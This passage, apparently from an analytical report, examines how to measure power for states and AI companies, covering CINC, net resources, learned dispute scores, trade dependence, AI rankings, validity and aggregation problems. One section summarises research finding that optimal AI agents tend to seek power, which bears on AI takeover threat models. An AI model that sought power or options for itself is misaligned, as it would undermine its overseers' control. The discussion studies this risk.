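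Changing weights are better for judging where an actor stood in each year, and fixed weights are better for tracking what it had. But whoever builds the index can make a score rise or fall at will by changing the weights. A reasonable compromise is to keep the weights fixed for a few years, announce each revision in advance, and calculate scores for the year of the change with both the old and new weights, so readers can see how much of the movement came from the revision. Revisions should be more frequent for AI. Time horizons grew from about one hour to 27 hours in twenty months, so weights for talent and compute that seemed right in early 2025 may already be wrong.

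### The date and the error range

A published score needs a date for each indicator as well as for the score itself. If a developer's compute quadruples every year, it grows by about 12 percent a month. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's estimated lead over Google DeepMind was 10 percent, so using a figure for OpenAI that was one month older than Google DeepMind's could have reversed their order. At that growth rate, a three-month difference in dates would create a false gap of about 41 percent between two equal companies.

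The score also needs an error range, preferably with the probability that one actor is ahead of another. Epoch AI gives 90 percent ranges for the companies' compute. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, OpenAI had about a 60 percent chance of leading Google DeepMind and more than a 90 percent chance of leading Anthropic. A table that only ranks the three companies doesn't show this difference in certainty.

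A builder has to calculate the range for a change in score separately, because errors that affect both years equally partly cancel out. The builder can draw one plausible set of errors and weights, use it to calculate both years' scores, and record the difference. Repeating this several thousand times gives a range for the change and the share of runs in which the actor rose. If an actor gains two points but rises in only 55 percent of the runs, the builder shouldn't report that it has become more powerful.

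## Whether power scores predict outcomes

An error range shows how far a score may be from the figure that perfect data would give. It doesn't show the score's validity, which is the degree to which it measures what its builder says it measures. Even if all the data behind CINC were exactly right, the index would still give steel production the same weight as military personnel, so a precise CINC score could still be a poor measure of power.

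In *Measurement Validity*, Adcock and Collier (2001) treat any interpretation of a score as a hypothesis that needs evidence. They found 37 adjectives that scholars had attached to "validity", and they argue that these should be understood as labels for different kinds of evidence about a single property. For power scores, the useful evidence comes from testing coverage, agreement and prediction.

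### Coverage, agreement and prediction

A coverage test compares a score's indicators with its builder's definition of power. If the builder defines power as the ability to prevail in a dispute, the score should include everything that decides disputes and nothing else. CINC does badly on this test because it has no indicator for alliances, technology or willingness to take losses.

An agreement test compares a power score with other measures of the same kind of power. The score should match those measures more closely than it matches measures of other things. For example, if a score of power over AI ranked countries exactly as GDP does, there would be no need for a separate score. Agreement between two scores is weak evidence when they use the same data, because any errors in the data affect both.

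A prediction test checks whether actors with high scores get the results that power should bring, such as winning disputes or securing better terms. This is the most demanding test, because someone can build an index that uses sensible-looking indicators and agrees with other indices without learning anything about who wins.

None of these tests can settle a disagreement over how to define power. Adcock and Collier imagine a critic who objects to a score of 5 out of 10 for Mexico on a democracy index for the years before 2000, when the long-dominant party handed over the presidency. The critic may think that the indicators don't fit the index's definition of democracy, or may reject the definition itself. Adcock and Collier treat only the first objection as a question of validity. Similarly, Correlates of War set out to measure material capabilities, so a reader who dislikes CINC because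 it leaves out attention is mostly asking for a different concept.

### Why outcomes are an imperfect test

Power is a capacity, so judging it only by results would confuse having power with using it. Chance alone also makes any single case an unreliable test of a score. If a score correctly gives one side a 70 percent chance of winning, that side will still lose about three times in ten. Researchers therefore need many cases, and should check whether the sides given a 70 percent chance win about 70 percent of the time.

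A more serious difficulty is that disputes are not a random sample of disagreements. Suppose strong states make 1,000 demands of weaker ones and would win 900 of the fights if every demand led to one. In 800 of those 900 cases, the weaker state knows its own situation well enough to see that it would lose, and it gives way at once.

| | Stronger side would win | Weaker side would win | Stronger side's success rate |
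|---|---|---|---|
| All demands | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Weaker side gives way at once | 800 | 0 | 100% |
| Disputes that actually occur | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The measure of strength correctly predicts the outcome of 90 percent of all the demands, but a researcher who studies only the 200 disputes would find that the stronger side wins half of them, and might conclude that the measure is worthless. Adding the 800 concessions would correct the error, but governments rarely announce that they have given in to a threat.

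The researcher also has to decide what counts as winning. The Korean War ended in 1953 with the two sides close to where they had begun, so it could be counted as a draw, as a success for the United States in defending South Korea, or as a success for China in keeping American forces away from its border. Each description concerns a different goal, and a different scope of power in Dahl's sense.

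A score can also predict outcomes well without measuring power. A score based on past successes would correctly predict further successes for a company that was merely lucky, such as the hypothetical company Dorn, as long as the views of the company's government didn't change.

For these reasons, a score's success rate means little on its own. Comparing it with the success rates of simple guessing and of other measures on the same cases is more informative.

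### Net resources and great-power rivalries

China's economy was larger than Britain's throughout the nineteenth century, yet Britain defeated China in both Opium Wars. Michael Beckley, an American political scientist, explains such results in *The Power of Nations* (2018) by costs that most measures leave out. A country has to feed, police and protect its people before it can use anything against a rival, and in a poor and populous country these costs take up most of what it produces. As a rough measure of what is left, Beckley uses an idea from the economic historian Paul Bairoch:

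net resources ≈ GDP × GDP per person

Beckley tested his measure of net resources against GDP and CINC, which measure gross resources. He examined four long rivalries in which one side had more gross resources and the other more net resources: Britain and China (1839–1911), Japan and China (1874–1945), Germany and Russia (1891–1917), and the United States and the Soviet Union (1946–1991). The side with more net resources came out ahead in each. His measure also predicted the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years more accurately than the gross measures did. He then put it into studies that leading journals had published in the previous five years, and it fitted the data better in most of them.

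The figures for Britain and China show how much the change can matter. The table uses estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, in 1990 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries.

| | China, 1820 | Britain, 1820 | China, 1870 | Britain, 1870 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP ($ billion) | 229 | 36 | 190 | 100 |
| GDP per person ($) | 600 | 1,706 | 530 | 3,190 |
| GDP × GDP per person (trillions) | 137 | 62 | 101 | 320 |

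In 1870 China's GDP was almost twice Britain's, but Britain had more than three times China's net resources. If both economies changed at a steady rate between the two dates, their net resources were about equal around 1840, during the First Opium War, and Britain had about twice as much as China by the Second Opium War (1856–1860). Britain won the first war easily, so neither measure would have predicted the result, but net resources come much closer because China's GDP was still almost four times Britain's.

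Four rivalries are a very small sample, and China lost two of them. Beckley had good reason to pick cases in which the measures disagree, because only those cases can show which measure is better. But countries with higher GDP per person also tend to have better technology, schools and administration. The richer side may have won because of those advantages rather than because it had fewer people to support.

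The formula also lets a country raise its score by losing its poorest people, because GDP times GDP per person equals GDP squared divided by population. Suppose a country has a GDP of 100 and 10 million people, half of whom produce 10 percent of its output. If that half left, its GDP would fall to 90, but its score would rise from 1,000 to 1,620. The government would have fewer people to feed, but it would also have half as many potential soldiers, so it is hard to believe that the country would be 62 percent more powerful.

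Net resources (GDP multiplied by GDP per person) do worse than GDP alone on the Vietnam War. The United States had a far larger economy than North Vietnam and was far richer per person, so multiplying the two widens the American lead in a war that the United States did not win. The same will happen whenever a large, rich country loses to a small, poor one. Net resources correct the exaggerated scores of large, poor countries such as nineteenth-century China, but they can't measure how much a side is willing to lose.

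### A score learned from past disputes

Researchers who want to know which of two states is stronger usually calculate a capability ratio:

capability ratio = A's CINC ÷ (A's CINC + B's CINC)

In the invented three-country world, Arden has a CINC score of 0.375 and Belmar 0.450. Arden's ratio is therefore 0.375 ÷ 0.825, or about 0.45, which makes Belmar a slight favourite.

Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well this ratio predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. It was barely better than random guessing. They then applied machine learning to the same underlying data to build a replacement, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score, which was about ten times better.

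A measure that predicts outcomes ten times better than a very poor one may still predict them only modestly well. If the capability ratio removed 1 percent of a forecaster's error, for instance, a measure ten times better would remove 10 percent and leave the other 90 percent. Many militarised disputes also end without a clear winner, and a ratio of strength may give a forecaster little help in predicting whether there will be one.

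Selection into disputes probably explains part of the ratio's failure, as in the example of the 1,000 demands, but it can't explain all of it. The DOE score uses the same data and is tested on the same selected disputes, so its better performance shows that the data contain useful information that the ratio doesn't use. CINC gives every component a weight of one sixth in every year and against every opponent. A learning algorithm can find, for example, that a large army helps only if the state can pay to equip it.

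That freedom brings a risk of fitting the past too closely. A state's population, steel output and army are distinctive enough to identify it, so an algorithm could learn that Britain usually won in the nineteenth century without learning why. Researchers guard against this by testing a model on cases left out of its training data. But if the test case is a British dispute of 1856 and the training data include British disputes of 1855 and 1857, the model can still identify Britain from its figures. A score meant for use in the 2030s needs to pass a stricter test, in which researchers train the model on disputes before 1945 and use it to predict the later ones.

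Knox, Lucas and Cho (2022) point out in *Testing Causal Theories with Learned Proxies* that a learned measure can also miss part of the concept it stands for, contain random noise, or pick up other factors. Such measures are common. Of 48 recent political science articles that used computational methods, more than two thirds estimated a stand-in for something the researchers couldn't observe.

Contamination matters especially for a score trained on outcomes. If rich states tend to have reliable allies, and allies help them win, then an algorithm trained only on data about wealth and victories will give wealth a weight that includes the allies' help. This is harmless for forecasting the next dispute, but it can mislead someone who wants to know whether power itself causes war, because the score now includes alliances and whatever else helped the winners. Knox and colleagues show that researchers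 can often still establish whether an effect exists and its direction, but generally can't recover its size.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Carroll and Kenkel repeated a 2008 study by William Reed and colleagues of how the risk of conflict depends on the match between a state's power and the benefits it enjoys. When they replaced the capability ratio with DOE scores, they found that conflict is always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits has much more power, which contradicts the original conclusions. They also repeated 18 other studies that include power only as a control variable. The DOE score usually improved the fit, both on the data used to estimate the models and on data held back. The improved fit makes the DOE score a better control, but it is only indirect evidence about power, because those studies were designed to explain other things and a contaminated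 measure can also fit them well.

The DOE score is better than Beckley's formula for forecasting disputes like those it was trained on. Beckley's formula is easier to trust in other cases, because it has no weights to tune and anyone can see why one country ranks above another. Neither measure has an equivalent for companies.

### Import dependence and negotiations

Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, test a measure based on trade, in the tradition of Hirschman's work on Nazi Germany. A's power over B depends on how much more B needs imports from A than A needs imports from B. Dependence counts for more in sectors with a low trade elasticity, in which buyers can't easily switch to another country's goods. In simplified form:

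A's power over B = average over sectors of [(B's import share from A − A's import share from B) ÷ trade elasticity]

Suppose there are only two sectors, with invented figures.

| Sector | B's imports that come from A | A's imports that come from B | Trade elasticity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 60% | 10% | 2 | 0.50 ÷ 2 = 0.25 |
| Clothing | 10% | 50% | 8 | −0.40 ÷ 8 = −0.05 |
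| **Average** | | | | **0.10** |

Without the elasticities, the two dependences nearly cancel, and A's average advantage is only 0.05 on a scale that runs to 1. Dividing by the elasticity makes machinery count four times as much as clothing, so B's dependence on A's machinery outweighs A's dependence on B's clothing. The measure also covers at least one source of power that CINC misses. It rates Taiwan as powerful because of its semiconductors, although its economy and total exports are not especially large.

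Liu and Yang calculated the measure for pairs of countries from 2001 to 2021 and compared it with about 19 million events between governments, ranging from offers to meet and appeals for economic cooperation to military threats. Most of these events have nothing to do with trade. When the imbalance of power between two countries rose by one standard deviation, their engagement rose by 38.4 percent the following year, or 18.8 percent when evaluated at the median.

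Negotiation could instead be increasing trade. To rule this out, Liu and Yang predicted each country's dependence from what it imported before 2000 and how its suppliers' exports to the rest of the world grew afterwards. If Chinese machinery exports grew worldwide, a country that already imported a lot of machinery would become more dependent on China whatever its diplomats did. The predicted changes in power also led to more engagement. The effect was stronger in sectors with low elasticities, complex products or many goods that the US government lists as critical, as we would expect if countries engaged because they feared a cut-off.

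However, a country that becomes more dependent may negotiate more without conceding anything. Liu and Yang acknowledge that they can't assess the results of the engagement, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Their study therefore supports the theory behind the measure but doesn't show that the country with the higher score gets its way. The event data are also uncertain because they come from news reports, and journalists may cover a country's diplomacy more closely as its exports grow.

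Governments also change their trade in response to politics. Liu and Yang looked at close elections that brought a new government to power in country A and so changed its relations with country B. When relations worsened, B increased its power over A in the years after the election, mostly by importing less from A. A fall of one standard deviation in the two countries' alignment moved B's power over A from the median to the 85th percentile. A high score can thus be a sign that a government expects trouble, which makes it harder to treat the score as the cause of the trouble that follows.

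Liu and Yang also built several variants of their measure, which agree closely with the main version. This shows that the exact formula doesn't matter much, but it is only weak evidence that the measure is valid, because measures built in similar ways are likely to miss the same aspects of power.

### The Soviet Union and China in CINC

In the 1980s the Soviet Union had a higher CINC score than the United States. In 1988 it made about 163 million of the world's roughly 780 million tons of steel, while the United States made about 91 million. That difference alone put the Soviet Union ahead by about 0.015. It also had more soldiers and more people. But its economy was probably no more than half the size of the American one, and it dissolved in 1991.

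The Soviet Union collapsed without a military defeat, so its collapse doesn't prove that CINC was wrong about who would have won a long conventional war in 1985. But the Cold War was also a contest of economies and alliances, and CINC was a badly misleading guide to how that contest was going. It counted Soviet steel and the Soviet army as strengths, even though much of the steel went into an economy that used it wastefully and the army cost more than the country could afford.

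China had overtaken the United States in CINC by the end of the 1990s. In 1996 China had about 21 percent of the world's people and the United States had less than 5 percent, which alone gave China an advantage of about 0.027 in the index. The two countries made similar amounts of steel. But American GDP was more than nine times China's at market exchange rates, and China had no aircraft carriers.

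Few if any experts would endorse this ranking, according to a post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations. The ranking might be true in the sense that the United States couldn't conquer China in an all-out war, but that is rarely what people want to know. The post presents an alternative measure by the political scientist Phil Arena, which relies mainly on military spending and uses spending per soldier to account for the quality of forces. The United States is far ahead of China on Arena's measure, but was roughly equal to the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

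Readers of the post pointed out that military spending figures are poor and that governments have reasons to falsify them. Others objected that the measure left out nuclear weapons, logistics and training. Arena replied that the measure was meant to compare roughly how well major powers can coerce others over limited issues, where nuclear threats are hardly believable. This defence is reasonable, but agreement with expert opinion is a weak test for any new measure, because experts can be wrong and a measure that always matched their opinions could not be used to correct them.

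The post distinguishes military strength, which a state can use now, from military potential, which it could turn into strength over time. CINC is closer to a measure of potential, which makes China's position in the 1990s seem more reasonable, because its industry and armed forces have grown enormously since then. The index was still a poor guide to what China could do in 1996. The Soviet Union's position is harder to justify because it never realized its potential.

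Beckley's measure gives a very different picture of the present. With the World Bank's figures for 2024, the United States has about ten times China's net resources at market exchange rates, or about 2.4 times after adjusting for lower Chinese prices. This adjustment matters more than most of the disputes over weights. Market rates are better for valuing goods a government buys abroad, and adjusted prices for soldiers' pay and weapons made at home. No outcome has yet shown whether CINC or Beckley's measure is more accurate for the two countries today. Their forces haven't fought each other since the Korean War, and the rare earth dispute of 2025 depended on a chokepoint that neither measure includes.

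A better general index may not fix this. *Deficiency of Disparity*, a study of how power transition theory handles particular conflicts, argues that CINC and GDP are too broad to predict them. In cases including Russia's defeat by Japan in 1905 and the wars in Afghanistan and Ukraine, it finds that the ability to move forces to the battlefield, military doctrine, geography and readiness were decisive. These all depend on where the war is fought and against whom, so a single score for each country can't include them.

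### Where AI rankings put China

AI rankings disagree about China by more than twenty places, mostly because they rank different things.

| Ranking | What it compares | China's place |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI's counts of AI publications and citations | Research output | 1st |
| Stanford HAI's count of notable AI models, 2025 | Leading models produced | 2nd |
| Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, 2024 edition | Research, industry, infrastructure and other pillars combined | 2nd |
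| Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index, 2024 edition | How well governments can use AI in public services | Outside the top 20 |

An index by Oxford Insights, a British consulting firm, gives equal weight to government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure, which limits how much China's large technology companies can raise its rank. It also counts qualities such as accountability and openly published data, which help citizens and outside researchers but may add little to the Chinese government's power over others. Oxford Insights did not set out to measure power, so China's rank below several countries that have never produced a leading AI model does not show that it is less powerful than they are.

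The United States also ranks much lower when countries are compared by how many of their people use AI. Microsoft estimated in *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) that about 28 percent of working-age Americans used generative AI in the second half of 2025, which put the United States 24th. The United Arab Emirates came first with 64 percent. Widespread use may make a country richer, but it could be a sign of dependence as much as of power, because most of the people in the Emirates who use AI depend on models that foreign companies control.

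Finding faulty measurement requires comparing figures that are meant to describe the same quantity. Stanford HAI and Epoch AI, for example, give different totals for the world's AI compute. Counts of publications and of notable models are a less obvious case. Both could indicate a country's research strength, but they rank China and the United States in opposite orders. The count of models is the better indicator of power over AI, because a count of papers leaves out the work that companies keep secret.

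Rankings may agree because they share data. Li and Yin's index and Stanford's tool both put the United States first and China second, but public counts of papers, patents, investment and notable models come from a few sources, and most index builders use the same ones. If those sources undercount Chinese models, every index that uses them will too. It would be more convincing if a composite index agreed with a measure made in a completely different way, such as a survey of which countries' demands foreign governments take into account.

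### What could test a score of AI companies

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have tested a power score for AI companies against outcomes, and almost no such scores exist. A researcher could run such a test by publishing scores for developers, suppliers and regulators on a fixed date, listing the disputes that follow, recording what each side wants before the dispute is resolved, and then checking who got it. Suitable disputes would include fights over AI laws, licensing decisions, lawsuits, and negotiations over chips or cloud contracts.

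The main obstacle to testing a power score is the small number of disputes. If a score predicted the winner 70 percent of the time, a test would need about 50 disputes to have a good chance of showing that the score beats a coin toss. At 60 percent, it would need about 200. Showing that the score beats a simple alternative, such as market value, would take many more, because only disputes in which the two measures predict different winners help to decide between them. If they differed in a quarter of disputes and the score was right in 60 percent of those, the test would need about 800 disputes. There are far fewer major disputes in AI each year, and many involve the same handful of companies.

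Selection would distort the result here as well, because companies rarely fight laws they are sure they can't stop, and legislators rarely propose laws that a powerful company is sure to block. A fair test would have to include draft laws that were quietly dropped and contract terms that a buyer accepted without objecting, which means interviewing the people involved.

Scores for a single dimension of power would be easier to test than composite scores. A composite that ranked Alphabet above California's DMV would have wrongly predicted the outcome of the freeway ban on Waymo, but a score for authority over driverless cars in California would have predicted it correctly. For chokepoint control, a researcher could check whether suppliers with higher scores in January raise their prices or obtain longer contracts over the next year. Sales and prices change every quarter, so this test would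 produce evidence much faster than one based on disputes. The researcher would still need to separate chokepoints from ordinary shortages, because a supplier can also raise its prices when demand temporarily exceeds supply.

The most convincing evidence would come from sudden changes that the companies didn't choose, similar to the close elections in Liu and Yang's study. One example is the American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips, which cut the computing power that some Chinese companies could rent abroad but affected those that relied on chips at home much less. If compute is a source of power, the companies that lost access should now get worse terms from customers, partners and suppliers than similar companies that didn't. A researcher could test this by comparing the contracts that both groups sign over the next year.

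## Whether a single number for power means anything

When a power index predicts badly, its builder may have chosen the wrong indicators or weights. Some political scientists argue that no choice would help, because an actor has no overall quantity of power to measure. They point to limits on what resources can be exchanged for, and they argue that power is a relationship between actors. Two more arguments, from measurement theory and voting theory, concern the arithmetic and apply to any composite index.

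### Power has no currency

Adding up an actor's resources requires a common unit. Wealth can be measured in dollars because the owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory. Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics*, points out that a state able to deter a nuclear attack can't trade that ability for the leadership of the developing world. According to Kitchen, a total could still work if states could easily convert one resource into another, or if a single issue dominated world politics, so that analysts could rate every resource by its effect on that issue. He argues that neither condition holds and that a single figure for national power in the abstract "makes little or no sense".

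Baldwin observes in *Money and Power* that soldiers and votes are as easy to count as pigs and gold. The difficulty is combining the counts into one number, which requires a common unit of value. In an economy with 500,000 goods and no money, each good would have 499,999 prices, one in terms of every other good. People solved this by agreeing to express all prices in terms of one good, such as gold, but they have made no such agreement about tanks, votes and official titles.

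States could perhaps agree on a unit. Guzzini (2009), in *On the measure of power and the power of measure*, recalls a 1969 lecture by the political scientist Daniel Frei, who thought that countries with a shared measure of power would no longer need to fight to find out who was stronger. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 came close to this for one kind of weapon. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of battleships and similar large warships, and Japan 315,000. The limits lasted until Japan withdrew in the 1930s. But the treaty didn't set how many tons of battleship equaled a division of infantry, so it couldn't be used to combine a navy and an army into one number.

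The best reply to this argument is that researchers can estimate a rate of exchange once they have named an outcome. Welsch gives an example from environmental science in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*. Phosphorus and nitrogen both over-fertilise water and soil, and a kiloton of phosphorus does about as much damage this way as ten kilotons of nitrogen. An index of the damage can therefore add the two, counting each kiloton of phosphorus as ten of nitrogen.

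Power resources could have similar rates. Carroll and Kenkel's score does something like this for military conflict: it is fitted to data on past disputes to estimate how much each component matters. The table gives invented figures for an AI company with two goals.

| Goal | Added chance of success from 10,000 more H100 equivalents | Added chance from $100 million more in cash | Cash that would help as much as the chips |
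|---|---|---|---|
| Build the best model next year | 4 percentage points | 2 percentage points | $200 million |
| Stop a draft law | 0.1 percentage points | 5 percentage points | $2 million |

A builder could easily add chips and cash together for either goal alone. But the chips are worth a hundred times as much cash for the first goal as for the second, whereas a factory's price is about the same whatever the buyer wants it for. A total for both goals would also require a value judgement about which goal matters more, as a single score for Senator Byrd does. The reply therefore justifies a score for one stated outcome, but not a total across outcomes.

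### Averaging over goals

Dahl defines power as something actor A has over a particular actor B on a particular matter. By this definition, an actor has many separate amounts of power and no total. Any overall ranking of states relies on a concept of power that isn't tied to a particular issue, and Baldwin calls that concept "virtually meaningless". When a strong state loses to a weak one, Baldwin suggests that its resources may have been wrong for that contest, like a great bridge hand in a game of poker. Commentators often say instead that it had good cards and played them badly.

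Two actors can also gain power over each other at the same time. When a chip supplier and an AI developer sign an exclusive contract, for example, each can do the other more harm than before. In an index like CINC, whose scores always add up to 1, their scores can both rise only if another actor's falls.

One could reply that a total is just an average over many opponents and goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power in this way. They wanted to know whether AI agents that pursue a goal as well as possible would tend to seek power, whatever the goal. In their model, an agent moves between positions, and a goal is a list of the rewards it gets for being in each position. The power of a position is the average, over many possible goals, of how well the agent could do from there:

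power of *s* = [(1 − γ) ÷ γ] × average over goals of (best total reward starting from *s* − reward for *s* itself)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent discounts each later step. The formula subtracts the reward for *s* because the agent is already in *s* and has no control over that reward. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose each position's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In a dead end, the agent gets the same reward forever, so its power is the average reward, 0.50. If the agent can either stay put or move permanently to one other position, it will choose the better of two random rewards, which averages 2/3, so its power is 0.67. If it can visit the other position but has to come straight back, its power is 0.61 when γ is 0.5. The measure therefore gives more power to agents with more options, as one would expect.

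The numbers depend on which goals go into the average, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. If the only goal that counts is to be in the dead end, the dead end has the most power. They answer that the usual order still holds for most sets of goals. The position with more options contains a copy of every option available at the other, so for any set of goals that favours the position with fewer options, relabelling the positions produces at least as many sets that favour the one with more.

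Counting options is a good way to measure the power of an agent whose goals are unknown, but it works less well in politics, where some outcomes matter more than others. An actor that could give a public building any of three names has more options than one that could only start or prevent a war, but hardly anyone would call the first actor more powerful.

The definition also assumes the agent always makes the best possible choice, so a badly run government would have as much power as a well-run one with the same options. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory from perfect behaviour to behaviour that an AI system has learned.

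When scoring real actors, the choice of goals affects the result as the choice of weights does in an ordinary index. The table gives invented chances of success for a regulator and a chip supplier.

| Goal | Regulator | Chip supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the release of a model | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Ban one use of AI | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Raise the price of chips | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| **Average of these three** | **0.50** | **0.40** |
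| Make chip buyers sign longer contracts | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| **Average of all four** | **0.40** | **0.48** |

The regulator leads on the first three goals, but adding a second goal about chip sales puts the supplier ahead. Whoever builds the score could weight the goals instead of counting them equally, but would then have to justify the weights.

Weights on goals are still easier to discuss than weights on steel or soldiers, because people can say which disputes they expect and which ones they care about. Baldwin cites the political scientists Harold and Margaret Sprout, who calculated that covering every state in every imaginable situation would take millions of estimates. They thought analysts could drop most of these situations, such as a war between Canada and the United States, and concentrate on the few that are likely to shape world politics. However, an unlikely dispute can matter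 more than a common one. Export licence disputes happen every month and an invasion of Taiwan may never happen, but many governments would give the invasion more weight. An average over a published list of goals means the actor's average power to achieve those goals, but the number becomes misleading when a reader sees it without the list.

### Changing the units

Suppose A has 4 units of one resource and 1 of another, while B has 1 and 3. If whoever builds the score then counts the second resource in units a tenth of the size, A's 1 becomes 10 and B's 3 becomes 30.

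| Rule | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, original units | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 3 = 4 | A |
| Sum, smaller second unit | 4 + 10 = 14 | 1 + 30 = 31 | B |
| Product, original units | 4 × 1 = 4 | 1 × 3 = 3 | A |
| Product, smaller second unit | 4 × 10 = 40 | 1 × 30 = 30 | A |

Nothing about A or B has changed, so a ranking that changes tells us partly about the units. Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, useful and legitimate information in the use of index numbers*, call a statement meaningful if every permitted change of scale leaves it true or leaves it false. Which changes are permitted depends on the kind of scale:

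- On a ratio scale, such as weight, money or a number of chips, zero is fixed and only the unit can change.
- On an interval scale, such as temperature, both the unit and the zero point can change. A temperature of 80 degrees Fahrenheit is twice 40, but the same temperatures in Celsius are 26.7 and 4.4, so "twice as hot" is meaningless.
- On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, only the order counts.

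The problem also arises with real data. Welsch uses figures from the Netherlands for 1980 and 1985, when sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare and phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The average of the two numbers fell from 258 to 255, which suggests less pollution. With phosphorus measured in hundreds of tons instead, the average rose from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean fell with either unit.

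Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, examined which rules pass this test. Their theorem for ratio scales has four conditions. All the values are positive, and the builder may change each indicator's unit independently of the others. The ranking is continuous, so that a tiny change in the data can't cause a sudden jump, and an actor that gains on one indicator without losing on another always does better. Under these conditions, the only rule that never depends on the units is the weighted product:

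score = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ, with every weight above zero

The product passes because a change of unit multiplies every actor's score by the same number, which leaves their order unchanged. The theorem does not determine what the weights should be. In the example, A leads with equal weights, but B would lead if the second resource had more than about 56 percent of the total weight.

Most builders would reply that they normalise each measure before adding it to the others. A share of the world total, for example, is the same whether they count single chips or thousands. But the normalised unit is also arbitrary, because it depends on the group of actors or on the builder's anchors. When it depends on the group, adding a new actor can reverse the order of two others.

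A better reply is to attach each weight to a unit, as the phosphorus index does. If a thousand chips are worth 2 points, one chip is worth 0.002 points, and the ranking is the same whether chips are counted singly or in thousands. Each weight is then a rate of exchange, and if the rates are genuine, the sum is sound. But a rate of exchange needs a stated outcome, so the dispute over units becomes the dispute over a common currency again.

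Multiplying the indicators doesn't fix most power scores either, because they include ratings that have no natural zero. Suppose A has 8 units of compute and a rating of 1 for legal authority, while B has 3 units and a rating of 3. B leads by 9 to 8. If the raters had started their scale at 1 instead of 0, each authority rating would be one point higher, and A would lead by 16 to 12. Welsch reports that when the indicators mix ratio scales with interval scales whose units can change separately, an index passes the test only if it depends on a single indicator. Some water quality indices have this problem because they combine temperature with weights of pollutants.

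The Human Development Index switched from a sum to a geometric mean in 2010. Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge (2019), in *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights*, use the switch as an example of a change that makes an index more robust to rescaling and penalises uneven scores. But the index still subtracts 20 years from every country's life expectancy before multiplying, so subtracting a different number could change the countries' ranking.

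Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. Roberts and colleagues point out that "my weight is 1,000 times what it was a year ago" is meaningful even though it is false, because it is false in every unit. Similarly, an index that multiplied steel by population would give the same ranking in any units but would still be a poor guide to power over AI.

### Dimensions as voters

A builder could avoid units altogether by using only each dimension's ranking of the actors. Combining those rankings is then like holding an election in which the dimensions vote and the actors are the candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are at least three candidates, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

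- It produces a consistent ranking from any possible set of votes.
- If every voter prefers X to Y, X ranks above Y.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the voters rank those two, and not on any other candidate.
- No single voter always decides the result.

In 2011 the philosopher Samir Okasha applied Arrow's impossibility theorem to the choice between scientific theories, with criteria such as accuracy and simplicity in place of voters. The same reasoning applies to a table of power. If each dimension only ranks the actors, every way of combining the rankings will violate at least one of the theorem's conditions.

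Letting the majority of dimensions decide can produce a cycle, in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. Welsch illustrates this with three pollutants measured at three dates. The table uses the same numbers for a company's resources.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Cash | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Staff | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Two of the three resources rose from the first year to the second, and two of the three rose from the second to the third. A yearly report would show the company gaining power twice in a row. But comparing the third year with the first would show a loss, because compute and cash are both lower.

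Adding up ranks avoids circular rankings but breaks the condition that the order of two actors shouldn't depend on a third. Suppose A beats B on three dimensions and B beats A on two, so A leads. Then a third actor, C, joins the list, ranking last on the first three dimensions and between B and A on the other two. If first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0, B has 7 points, A has 6 and C has 2. Adding C has put B ahead of A, though neither of them has changed. Welsch considers this harmless if the list of actors never changes, but a list of AI companies would change.

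The main way around Arrow's theorem, which Okasha took from the economist Amartya Sen, is to use more information than rankings. The rules covered by the theorem can't distinguish a lead of one chip from a lead of a million. Once the builder can use the size of each lead, some rules become possible, and which ones depends on what the indicators have in common. The table compares Arrow's result with those that Welsch reports from joint work with Ebert, for rules that are continuous and never penalise a gain.

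| What the builder knows | Rules that pass |
|---|---|
| Rankings only | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Sizes, but each indicator has its own unit and zero point | Only rules that follow one indicator |
| Sizes with a natural zero, but each indicator has its own unit | Weighted product |
| Sizes in a common unit, with separate zero points | Weighted sum |
| Sizes in a common unit with a natural zero | Many, including sums and products |

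Chips, dollars and researchers fit the third row, and legal ratings fit the second at best. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't rule out power scores in general, although it does count against adding up ranks. Anyone building a score still has to find a common unit or settle for multiplying the measures together.

The philosopher Michael Morreau has proposed another way around the problem. A voting rule has to handle any opinions voters might hold, but a given set of theories can have only one ranking by simplicity, so a rule for choosing between theories needn't work for every imaginable set of rankings. The same is true of a power table for a single year. The argument helps less with an annual index, because the builder has to fix the rule before seeing the later data.

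### Comparisons that don't need a total

An actor that leads another on every dimension ranks higher whatever the weights or units, but when two actors are closely matched, one of them will seldom lead on everything. With six unrelated dimensions, this would happen in only about one in 32 comparisons. It would happen more often in practice, because actors with more money tend to have more chips and staff too.

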